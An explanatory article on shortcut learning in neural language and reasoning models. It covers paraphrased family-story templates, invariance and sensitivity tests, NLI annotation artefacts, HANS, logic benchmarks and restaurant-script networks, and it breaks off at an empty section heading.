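# Shortcut learning and reliance on wording in neural reasoning models, tested with paraphrased story templates

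## A family story and two ways to answer it

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model reaches right answers by a rule its developers did not intend, which works on familiar data but fails when the data change. In models that read text, this rule often relies on wording. A model that answers questions about short stories may work out how the characters are related, or it may rely on phrases that tend to accompany certain answers. Its score looks the same either way as long as those phrases and answers continue to appear together.

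Researchers try to distinguish these two possibilities by writing the same story facts in many different ways. They hold some versions out of training, then check whether the model still answers correctly on those. People draw different conclusions from this test, and a small example helps to distinguish them.

### One story in two wordings

Alice is Bob's mother, and Jim is Alice's father. What relation is Jim to Bob? He is Bob's grandfather. The example comes from Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, a collection of family stories for testing how models reason. A writer could turn the two facts into a story like this:

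> Jim drove his daughter Alice to the station. Alice had promised her son Bob a present.

Or like this:

> Bob was cross with his mother, Alice, because she had forgotten to ring her father, Jim.

The texts share little besides the three names and a few small words (his, her, had, to), but a careful reader gives the same answer to both.

Now imagine two computer systems that both answer correctly when they get the station story. One of them, the rule system, first turns the text into facts: Jim is a parent of Alice, Alice is a parent of Bob, Jim is male. It then applies a rule in which the letters can stand for anybody:

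parent(X, Z) and parent(Z, Y) → grandparent(X, Y)

With Jim as X, Alice as Z and Bob as Y, the rule gives "Jim is a grandparent of Bob". The conclusion leaves out Alice because she only links the other two. Jim's sex then determines whether the answer is "grandfather" or "grandmother".

The phrase system outputs "grandfather" whenever a story contains the words "had promised her son". It has no representation of Jim or of families. In the stories it trained on, those words appeared only where the answer was "grandfather", because whoever wrote the stories happened to use that sentence only for grandfathers.

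Both systems are still right when Frank, Nancy and Pedro replace Jim, Alice and Bob, and they would still be right after a thousand such replacements. The story about the forgotten phone call distinguishes the two systems because it contains no promise, so the phrase system has no basis for an answer.

The *surface form* of a story is its words, word order and sentence patterns. Its *relational structure* is who is related to whom and how, together with the rules for combining those relations. The station story and the phone-call story have the same relational structure but different surface forms, so each is a *rewording*, or paraphrase, of the other.

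A *story template* is a text with slots for names: "[X] drove his daughter [Z] to the station. [Z] had promised her son [Y] a present." A program can fill the slots to produce thousands of stories with the same facts. Templates are also common outside family stories. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) took the sentence "I didn't love the food", replaced the negation, verb and noun with slots, and generated every combination to test software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. A *held-out wording* is a template that researchers keep out of training and use only in the test.

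### Why an ordinary test misses the difference

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units. During training, it processes examples (the training data), and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) whenever the output is wrong. Researchers then evaluate the network on separate test data, so that it cannot score well merely by memorizing the training examples.

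Test data usually comes from splitting one collection at random, which makes the test examples new but of the same kind as the training examples. If every family story in the collection comes from the same dozen templates, the test stories will have different names but the same telltale phrases, so both imaginary systems will pass.

In a toy experiment, a real network did what the phrase system does. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer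 matched the category, it did no better than random guessing, so it had learned to go by position. This shortcut showed up only on test data unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution data.

The classic case of this is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst described his tests of the horse in *Clever Hans* (1907). When he showed Hans cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests if nobody present did. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Questioners jerked their heads slightly upward when the taps reached the number they expected, and Hans stopped at the jerk.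 Pfungst then used this cue to get wrong answers. He asked for 3 plus 4, did not move until the fourteenth tap, and got 14; 26 tests of this sort gave similar results. Machine-learning researchers later used the horse's name for models that rely on unintended cues, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

### The models under test

A wording is held out only if it is absent from the model's training data. A model trained *from scratch* starts with random weights and processes only the stories that the researcher supplies, so the researcher can list every sentence pattern in them and confirm that a held-out wording is not among them.

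The developers of a *pre-trained* language model have already trained it on a vast and varied body of text. This stage involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of data, such as a few thousand family stories. A researcher can easily keep a template out of the fine-tuning data, but it is much harder to establish whether something close to it occurred in the pre-training text, particularly when the developer has not published that text. Many experiments on recent models involve no fine-tuning. The researcher puts the story and the question into the prompt and reads the answer.

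A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. For the station story, it might write that Alice is Jim's daughter and Bob is Alice's son, so Jim is Bob's grandfather. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that didn't write out steps answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on coffee.

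Researchers compare such models using a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. A high score is no evidence of whether a model relies on particular wording unless the benchmark includes tasks that vary the wording.

### Changing the words, the facts or the combination

An *invariance test* changes the wording and keeps the right answer. How much it reveals depends on how far the wording moves. The mildest change to the station story is to swap its two sentences:

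> Alice had promised her son Bob a present. Jim drove his daughter Alice to the station.

Jim is still the grandfather, and the phrase system still gets it right because the phrase it relies on is still there after the move. The phone-call story is a stronger test, since it replaces the phrase along with nearly everything else. Testing a model only on reordered facts can make it look almost unaffected by presentation. In the logic problems of *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reshuffling the stated facts changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points, but rewriting the facts in full lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by a further 9.1 and 11.2 points.

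A wrong answer on a new wording doesn't prove that a model is a phrase system, though, because a rule system also has to read the facts in a story before it can combine them. If its reading step can handle "his daughter" and "her son" but fails on a subordinate clause about a phone call, it will extract the wrong facts and then apply a correct rule to them.

Passing an invariance test is also ambiguous, because a program that always outputs "grandfather" passes every such test on grandfather stories. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) examines whether models pick out the same morally relevant features when irrelevant details change. It notes that a model that produced generic content would look perfectly invariant by its method but have no sensitivity at all.

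For that reason researchers also need the *sensitivity test*, which keeps most of the wording and changes the right answer. One word is enough:

> Jim drove his sister Alice to the station. Alice had promised her son Bob a present.

Jim is now Bob's uncle. The rule system extracts a different fact, applies a different rule (a mother's brother is an uncle) and correctly outputs "uncle". The phrase system finds its phrase and outputs "grandfather", as does the program that always gives that answer. Pfungst used the same method with the fourteenth tap, when he left the cue working but made it point to a wrong answer.

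*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same pair of tests to models that score how well a caption fits a picture. Paraphrasing the caption should leave the score unchanged, while giving it the wrong object, colour or number should lower the score. Ribeiro and colleagues pair their invariance test with a "directional expectation test", which is somewhat broader because it also covers changes after which the answer only shouldn't move in the wrong direction.

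Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two pre-trained language models from the late 2010s, fine-tuned to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. Both were right about 91% of the time on standard test data. The researchers then used templates to generate pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", which mean the same thing. BERT got 65.8% of these wrong and RoBERTa 98.6%. On pairs like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", which use nearly the same words but mean different things, BERT got 97.4% wrong and RoBERTa 100%. The standard test evidently did not measure whether the models kept track of who does what to whom. These are old models, and their failure rates are no guide to current ones.

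The remaining thing to vary is the combination of rules. *Systematic generalisation* means applying known rules correctly in combinations that did not occur in training. Suppose a model has trained on plenty of two-fact stories. Some of them teach that a father's son is a brother, others that a mother's brother is an uncle, and no training story requires both rules at once. The test story does:

> Jim drove his daughter Alice to the station. Alice had promised her son Bob a present. On the platform they met Jim's son Tom.

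What relation is Tom to Bob? Tom is a son of Alice's father, so he is Alice's brother and therefore Bob's uncle. The number of stated relations that a solver must combine is the *chain length*, written *k*. The opening story has *k* = 2 and this one has *k* = 3. Researchers can make the problem harder by increasing *k* without adding any new rule, but each extra relation usually adds a sentence, so the model faces more text as well as more steps.

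A rule system handles Tom only if it can feed the result of one rule into another. One built to apply a single rule and stop would be right on every two-fact story, in any wording, and fail here. That is why good results on rewording do not carry over automatically to longer chains. For the two imaginary systems, assuming that the rule system reads each text correctly and can apply its rules repeatedly, the tests come out as follows:

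| Story | Right answer | Rule system | Phrase system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station story with new names | grandfather | grandfather | grandfather |
| Station story, sentences swapped | grandfather | grandfather | grandfather |
| Phone-call story (invariance test) | grandfather | grandfather | a guess, with no phrase to match |
| "Daughter" becomes "sister" (sensitivity test) | uncle | uncle | grandfather |
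| Question about Tom (systematic generalisation) | uncle | uncle | grandfather |

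## What a shortcut is and why training finds it

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its place among all possible decision rules. A decision rule is anything that maps inputs to outputs, such as a look-up table, a set of logical rules or a trained network.

The possible rules form nested sets. Suppose a collection of family stories comes from a dozen templates, and a network trains on half of the stories. The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as always answering "grandfather". The next set contains the rules that get the training stories right. One of these is a look-up table that stores each training story, names included, with its answer, so it fails when Frank replaces Jim. The third set contains the rules that also work on the other half of the collection, which has new names but the same templates. Both the phrase system and the rule system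 belong here. The innermost set contains the rules that still work when the templates change too, which leaves only the rule system. Shortcuts are the rules, such as the phrase system, that work on familiar templates but fail on new ones.

The definition leaves open which changes in conditions a rule should handle. A system that reads only English fails on a Finnish translation, but nobody would call its reliance on English a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution depends on who is judging, so anyone who calls a rule a shortcut has to name the task and the range of conditions the rule should cover. For the family stories, a reasonable choice is to work out the relation from text in any ordinary English wording.

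### Overfitting, correlations and rules of thumb

The look-up table is an example of *overfitting*, which means fitting the training examples so closely that the model fails on new examples of the same kind. An ordinary test exposes overfitting but not a shortcut. Adding more stories from the same dozen templates makes it harder for a network to rely on memorizing each one, but it doesn't discourage the shortcut, because the phrase still predicts the answer in every new story. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually still allow shortcuts.

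A *spurious correlation* is a property of the data. In the story collection, "had promised her son" is correlated with "grandfather" whether or not anyone trains a network on it. A network has a shortcut only if its answers depend on the phrase. Finding such a correlation in a dataset is easier than showing that a particular model relies on it.

A model can rely on words without taking a shortcut. The rule system needs the words "his daughter" to extract the fact that Jim is Alice's parent. Those words have that meaning in any English story, whereas the link between a promise and a grandfather holds in only one collection. A link can also be acceptable without being certain. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sentiment analysis, where a model is supposed to learn that "happy" usually goes with a positive opinion. This heuristic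 is legitimate because the task calls for a good guess and the word remains informative in new texts. In deductive logic, no such pattern should affect the answer.

### When a model already knows the answer

A harder case is when a model answers correctly without using the story. Suppose the story is about Elizabeth, her son Charles and his son William, and the question is how Elizabeth is related to William. A pre-trained model may answer "grandmother" because its training text contained a lot about the British royal family.

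Using prior knowledge of the royal family is fine when the task is to answer questions about that family, but it is a shortcut when the task is to work out relations from the story supplied. Changing the story exposes the shortcut. If the story makes Elizabeth the sister of Charles, she becomes his children's aunt, but a model that relies on prior knowledge still outputs "grandmother".

Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case, in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart but were in fact smelling the paint. This worked well for getting through the maze, and it was a shortcut only because the experimenters were interested in colour vision.

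### Answering without the premise

Much of the early evidence on shortcuts in text comes from *natural language inference*. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). To build a large dataset called SNLI, researchers showed photo captions to crowd workers, who wrote one hypothesis for each label. A later dataset, MultiNLI, used premises from more varied sources, including fiction and telephone speech.

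Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, although without the premise a system should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI's two test sets it was right 53.9% and 52.3% of the time, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

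The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a contradiction, workers often negated something or said that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts nearly any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For neutral sentences, workers tended to add a reason or purpose, which made the sentences longer. The instructions influenced their wording too. The sample premise had two dogs running through a field, and the matching entailment mentioned animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues call such regularities *annotation artefacts*.

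Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also tested a neural network that was given only the hypotheses, using ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, but not on the other four. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On a dataset that researchers had generated from templates, with hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing", it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which was also given the premises, had scored 80.6%.

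This last result resembles the royal family case. People who dismiss something generally know they are doing so, and a classifier could exploit that without any premise. It could also exploit quirks of the dataset, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. Poliak and colleagues think that using world knowledge may be defensible as part of understanding language, though it goes against the spirit of the task, and that relying on dataset quirks is harder to defend.

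Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that receive both sentences take the same shortcut as their hypothesis-only classifier. They split the test data into an easy part, which the classifier had got right, and a hard part, which it had got wrong. Three leading models, trained on both sentences, were right on 92% to 93% of the easy SNLI examples and 69% to 73% of the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on the artefacts. The gap supports this, but even on the hard part the models were about twice as accurate as random guessing among three labels, so they must have been using the premise to some extent.

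Deleting the easy examples from the training data does not solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a clue that the hypothesis is not a contradiction.

### The word-overlap rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, chose rules that a model might have learned and wrote examples on which those rules fail. The broadest, the *lexical overlap* rule, accepts any hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", the rule gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

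Under the *subsequence* rule, a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly imply "The actor danced". Under the *constituent* rule, a premise implies any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly imply "The artist slept".

McCoy and colleagues had reason to suspect that models learn these rules. In the MultiNLI training data, they counted 2,158 examples that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

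They then built a test set called HANS from 30 templates, with 1,000 sentence pairs from each. The rules give the right answer for only half of the pairs. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On the HANS pairs where the rules are right, it scored between 95% and 99%. Where the rules are wrong, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, where chance is 50%. Three older models scored no higher than 11% on any of these three types.

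General difficulty does not explain this pattern well. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample of HANS right, and three linguists got 97%. The crowd workers' mistakes were split almost evenly between the two answers, while nearly all of BERT's favored the same one. Earlier work had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, yet it got none of the HANS pairs right when the only change was that the subject and object swapped places. McCoy and colleagues infer that BERT probably had the grammatical information and that training on MultiNLI did too little to make it use that information.

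Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to about 100%. In a further experiment, the added examples included many passive sentences that don't entail their hypothesis but omitted those that do. BERT got every example of the omitted type right before this training and none right afterwards. It may have replaced one shortcut with another by learning that a passive premise means no entailment.

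### Six shortcuts in larger models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, put similar questions to eight larger language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA2 models, without fine-tuning them. Their Shortcut Suite covers six shortcuts: the three HANS rules, negation, position and style. To test negation, they appended a harmless true statement, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis. To test position, they added strings of phrases like "and red is red" to the start or end of a sentence. To test style, they used a program to rewrite the premises in biblical English.

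GPT-4 scored 85.6% on a standard sample of MultiNLI. It no longer relied on lexical overlap, scoring 100% on the pairs where that rule gives the wrong answer, but it scored 73.5% on the corresponding subsequence pairs and 80.0% on the constituent pairs. The harmless negation lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI to 54.3% and made it choose "contradiction" more often. The position and style changes lowered its accuracy to 67.4% and 70.0%. The style result is the hardest to interpret, because a program that rewrites text can also change its meaning.

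Yuan and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its steps notably reduces its reliance on shortcuts, but their GPT-4 results are mixed. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 94.0% on the misleading constituent pairs and fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on the misleading subsequence pairs. One of the largest gains they cite is the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model's rise from 0.8% to 41.7% on the misleading constituent pairs. However, its accuracy on the constituent pairs where the rule is right fell from 95.9% to 53.9%. The model predicted "entailment" less often, but because the two groups are equally large, its overall accuracy stayed at about 48%.

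A model's written reasoning steps can also contain the shortcut. Google's Gemini-Pro was given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers". Its analysis described the two as syntactically identical, and it then answered "entailment".

Their finding that larger models are more prone to shortcuts depends on the prompt. When the prompt contained a few solved examples, the three LLaMA2 models, from smallest to largest, scored 75.3%, 48.5% and 3.6% on the misleading overlap pairs. Without solved examples, they scored 40.0%, 42.2% and 40.7%. All eight models date from before the first reasoning models, so these figures don't cover reasoning models. HANS had been public for years, and some of the models' training data may have included it.

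### Why the larger cue wins

These studies establish that models learn shortcuts. A very small model is enough to show why training would produce them even when a better rule is available.

Suppose a model has to decide between "grandfather" and "uncle". The label *y* is +1 for grandfather and −1 for uncle. Each story supplies two numbers. The surface cue, which stands for a telltale phrase, is 3*y*, and the relational cue, which stands for the actual family relation, is *y*. Both always agree with the label, but the surface cue is three times as large. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results:

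score = w₁ × surface cue + w₂ × relational cue

A positive score means "grandfather" and a negative one "uncle". Multiplying the score by *y* gives the *margin*, which is positive whenever the answer is right:

margin = 3w₁ + w₂

Training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)). Each weight changes in proportion to the size of its cue times *p*, the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer. The surface weight therefore grows three times as fast as the relational weight, so w₁ = 3w₂ throughout. The margin is 9w₂ + w₂ = 10w₂, and nine tenths of it comes from the surface cue.

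A sensitivity test that keeps the phrase and changes the family reverses the surface cue. The margin becomes −9w₂ + w₂ = −8w₂, which is negative for every story, so every answer is wrong even though the relational cue still indicates the correct one.

If the phrase is missing, however, the surface cue is zero and the margin is w₂, which is small but positive, so every answer is right. A held-out template that lacks the phrase and one that uses it misleadingly would therefore give opposite impressions of the same model. Unlike the pure phrase system, this model has learned something about the relation, but the phrase has more influence on its answer when the two conflict.

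The surface cue also slows learning of the relational cue. Suppose each adjustment equals *p*, the probability of the wrong answer, times the size of the cue. At the start *p* is 0.5, so after one step the weights are 1.5 and 0.5 and the margin is 5. *p* then drops to about 0.0067, which makes the next adjustment about 75 times smaller than the first. With the relational cue alone, the margin after one step would be 0.5 and *p* would still be about 0.38, so the relational weight would grow about 56 times as fast as it does with both cues. Researchers call this effect *gradient starvation*, because a feature that already predicts the labels leaves little error from which the model can learn other features. Geirhos and colleagues point to a related effect in animals, which sometimes fail to associate a new signal with food if an earlier signal already predicts the food.

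The difficulty is greater in a neural network, because the network has to learn to construct the relational cue by identifying the people, extracting the facts and combining them. It has to learn these steps from the same shrinking error signal. Recognizing a fixed phrase is much simpler to learn. The general tendency of training to settle on simple functions when several fit the data is called *simplicity bias*.

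Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to several sources. Standard training algorithms favour simple functions, and the usual loss, also used in the example, lets learning stop once a simple predictor works. What counts as simple also depends on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image, could not have sorted stars from moons by position as the earlier network did.

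The number 3 in the example is an assumption. If the relational cue were the larger one, training would favour it instead, so the example explains shortcut learning only if surface cues are easier to learn. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that they are easier to learn for reading questions. The researchers built two synthetic datasets and marked which questions a shortcut could answer. Models learned those questions earlier than the others, and a high proportion of them in the training data hindered the models from learning the harder skills later.

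The example also assumes that the phrase always appears with the same answer in training. If some training stories pair it with the opposite answer, the model gets those right only when w₂ is more than three times w₁. Long training would eventually produce such weights, but a few exceptions change them only slightly at first. MultiNLI's 261 exceptions, half of which can be explained by negation, were evidently too few to stop BERT from relying on the shortcut.

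### Shortcuts that do not depend on wording

Zhang and colleagues found shortcuts even in problems with no variation in wording. In SimpleLogic, their family of logic problems, every fact has a form like "Alice is happy" and every rule has a form like "If smart and cautious, sad". The adjectives are arbitrary labels. The model has to decide whether the facts and rules imply that a given adjective applies to Alice, which takes zero to six steps of deduction.

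Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with *n* layers can, given the right weights, solve any SimpleLogic problem of up to *n* − 2 steps. They wrote out such weights by hand for the standard version of BERT, which then made no mistakes on problems of up to ten steps. They wanted to know whether training would find a solution like that.

Two methods generated the training problems. In the *rule-priority* method, a program picks facts and rules at random and then computes which adjectives follow. In the *label-priority* method, it first decides at random which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but some kinds of problem are more common under one method than the other. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent by the number of deduction steps.

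| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds at once produced high accuracy on both. But when the researchers changed the label-priority method slightly so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

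One of the cues was the number of rules. An extra rule can make a new conclusion provable but can never make a provable one unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". The answer was "true" for 92.7% of the rule-priority problems with 80 rules. Unlike the crowd workers' negations, which were an accident of how people wrote SNLI, this regularity follows from logic and appears in any collection not deliberately built to exclude it.

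Zhang and colleagues did remove this statistic, for problems with up to 80 rules, by generating ten times as many problems as they needed and discarding the surplus. A BERT trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the earlier one. Removing several such statistics together quickly becomes impractical. Balancing just one combination of three would have required generating at least 55 times as many problems as they kept.

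They conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That is hard to dispute for the model trained on label-priority problems, which was close to guessing on two-step rule-priority problems. It is less clear for the model trained on rule-priority problems, which got 99.3% of two-step label-priority problems right. That result would also fit a model that does short deductions properly and falls back on statistics for long ones. The findings also don't transfer directly to current systems, because BERT has to answer in a single pass, whereas a reasoning model can write down one deduction and continue from it.

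Rewording a story doesn't change the number of facts it states. If that number happens to correlate with certain answers, a model can rely on it and still pass every invariance test.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers often train reasoning models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a *process reward* also depends on the steps leading to it. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that outcome rewards favour shortcuts.

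They write S for the shortcut feature, C for the features that sound reasoning would use and R for the reward. They assume that, on the training problems, R is independent of C given S, so reasoning adds nothing to how well the shortcut predicts the reward. They also assume that S takes far fewer examples to learn than C. A model can therefore earn nearly the full reward from S alone, and training tends towards that solution because it is easier to reach. More training problems of the same kind do not help, since the shortcut works on those as well. They argue that a process reward would help, because a shortcut that leads straight to the answer does not supply valid steps along the way.

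The logistic regression above is a small example of this, but real training data may not meet the first assumption, which requires a shortcut that works on practically all the training problems. A varied set of hard mathematics problems may not have one. Chen and colleagues also take the preference for the easier solution from the general tendency towards simplicity and do not derive it. They acknowledge that their conclusion is weaker where the shortcut is itself hard to learn or the proper reasoning is comparatively simple.

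The experiment used three fairly small models and 472 problems from a mathematics benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each problem with an altered rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. When trained with outcome rewards, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 79.2% on the original problems and 43.6% on the altered ones. When trained with process rewards, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. The other two models showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Models trained with outcome rewards often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated by the old one.

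The shortcut in this experiment is ordinary arithmetic, and it is a shortcut only because the altered problems require something else. The models had learned it long before they received any reward. Chen and colleagues do not report scores from before either kind of training, so outcome rewards may have strengthened the habit or just failed to weaken it. They did not test cues in the wording of a problem, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for models with more than 100 billion parameters.

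## Stories built from templates, from restaurant scripts to family relations

When researchers train a small network from scratch on computer-generated stories, they choose every regularity in those stories, so in the test they can break one regularity at a time and leave the rest of the story unchanged.

### A restaurant script with one rule broken

In *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models*, Puebla, Martin and Doumas (2019) trained networks on stories from five scripts, each for a kind of outing, such as a trip to a restaurant, a park or an airport. In the restaurant script, two people decide to go to a restaurant, which is expensive or cheap and far away or near. One of them orders wine, one pays the bill, and one leaves the waiter a big tip, a small tip or none. The waiter then gives one of them change.

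After the story, the network gets a one-word question, such as "tipped", and must output the whole statement containing that word, such as "Anne tipped waiter big". The answer always appears in the story, so the network only has to keep track of who did what, without combining facts. Cognitive scientists describe this as binding a *filler* (Anne) to a *role* (the person who tips).

The researchers trained two copies of each network. In one copy's training stories, certain characters never appeared in certain scripts. Lois and Albert, for example, never went to a restaurant, though they appeared in other stories. The other copy trained on stories in which all the characters appeared in all the scripts. In both sets of stories, every expensive restaurant was far away and every cheap one was near.

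One of the two networks, the Story Gestalt model, is a 1992 design that compresses a story into a single pattern of activity and answers questions from that pattern. The other is a sequence-to-sequence network with attention, the design Google used for machine translation in the 2010s. It can use any word of the story as it produces each word of its answer. It also starts with word vectors, lists of numbers derived from a large body of text, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. The table gives the percentage of answers in which every detail was right.

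| Test stories | Story Gestalt | Sequence-to-sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 87.2 | 95.4 |
| Character new to the script | 7.9 | 99.6 |
| Statements in shuffled order | 65.4 | 52.3 |
| Regularity reversed | 21.6 | 15.5 |

When a story put Lois in a restaurant, the Story Gestalt model usually replaced her with a character who regularly appeared in restaurant stories, such as Barbara or Clement. The sequence-to-sequence network did not make this error. Puebla and colleagues attribute its success to its attention mechanism and note that the word vectors for "Lois" and "Anne" are similar to begin with.

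Both networks failed when the regularity was reversed. When the story stated that an expensive restaurant was near, they usually answered that it was far away. This was worse than guessing randomly between "near" and "far", which would have been right about half the time. The reversal is a sensitivity test, unlike shuffling the statements, which is an invariance test.

Puebla and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on statistical regularities rather than the relations in the stories. They think a system that represents roles and fillers separately, and can link any filler to any role, would pass all three tests easily. They doubt that traditional neural networks can explain human language, but they leave open whether newer designs, including networks with an addressable memory, could do better.

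The reversed stories are good evidence of what these networks did, but weaker evidence of what such networks can learn. In training, a network could answer the question about distance from either the stated distance or the price, and no training story penalized using the price. Inferring distance from price is useful when a story leaves the distance out, and the Story Gestalt model can fill such gaps. The error occurs when the inference overrides a distance stated in the story. The sequence-to-sequence network's 99.6% also shows that it could put a character into a role she had never filled in that script.

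None of these tests changed the wording, because each statement had only one form.

### Networks with a separate memory

In *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019) respond to these results with networks that have extra memory. Their stories describe a visit to a coffee shop with a poetry reading and have six roles: a customer, a friend, a master of ceremonies, a poet, a drink and a dessert. The network receives a stripped-down story one word at a time, followed by a query such as "qpoet", and must output the poet's name. Each word is a random list of 50 numbers, so the network gets no help from similarities between words.

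The researchers compared four *recurrent* networks, which carry an internal state forward from word to word. Two were standard designs, a plain recurrent network and a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), which has gates that control what it keeps and discards. The other two had extra memory. A Fast Weights network has a second set of connections that changes while it processes a story. A neural Turing machine can write to a table of memory slots and read from it later. In the journal version of the paper, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) replaced the neural Turing machine with a related design, the differentiable neural computer.

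When training used only six fillers for each role, all four networks scored 0% on stories with new names. This was below the roughly 2% expected from random guessing because the networks always output a name from the training stories. The researchers then gave every filler in every story a new random vector, so that memorizing names would not help. The two networks with extra memory learned to answer all six queries. The LSTM learned only to name the customer, who always appears at the same place in the story. In the journal version, much larger LSTMs reached only 25% to 30%.

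Networks with extra memory therefore needed varied training stories to learn the task, and the LSTM did not learn it even with varied stories. The researchers acknowledge that other networks without a separate memory might learn it.

They also trained networks with 1,000 fillers, keeping each filler out of one of four roles, then tested every filler in the role it had never had. The networks with extra memory scored 100%. Chen and colleagues call this a test of "correlation violation", the same name Puebla and colleagues gave their test with the near but expensive restaurant. It is closer to the test that sent Lois to the restaurant, which the sequence-to-sequence network could already handle. Neither version of the paper includes an experiment that trains a network on one statement that perfectly predicts another and then reverses the link.

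In the closest experiment, from the journal version, fillers for some roles tended to have higher numbers in half of their vector positions, and fillers for other roles tended to have lower ones. When the researchers blanked out the filler the network was asked for, the Fast Weights network output a vector typical of the role. When the filler was present, the network usually recalled it correctly, even if it was atypical. It therefore generally used statistics for gaps and the text for everything else, which the restaurant networks failed to do. However, about one filler in ten went against the tendency in training, while the restaurant rule had no exceptions.

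No network consistently succeeded on shuffled stories after training on a single fixed order of events. For the test, the researchers moved the last few events to the front. With a fixed order, a network can find the poet by counting words, much as the network in the earlier toy experiment could sort stars from moons by position. In the main experiment, where the order of events varied, the network stored the fillers for different roles in different memory slots and went back to the matching slots when it got the query.

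### Asking for the same fact in another way

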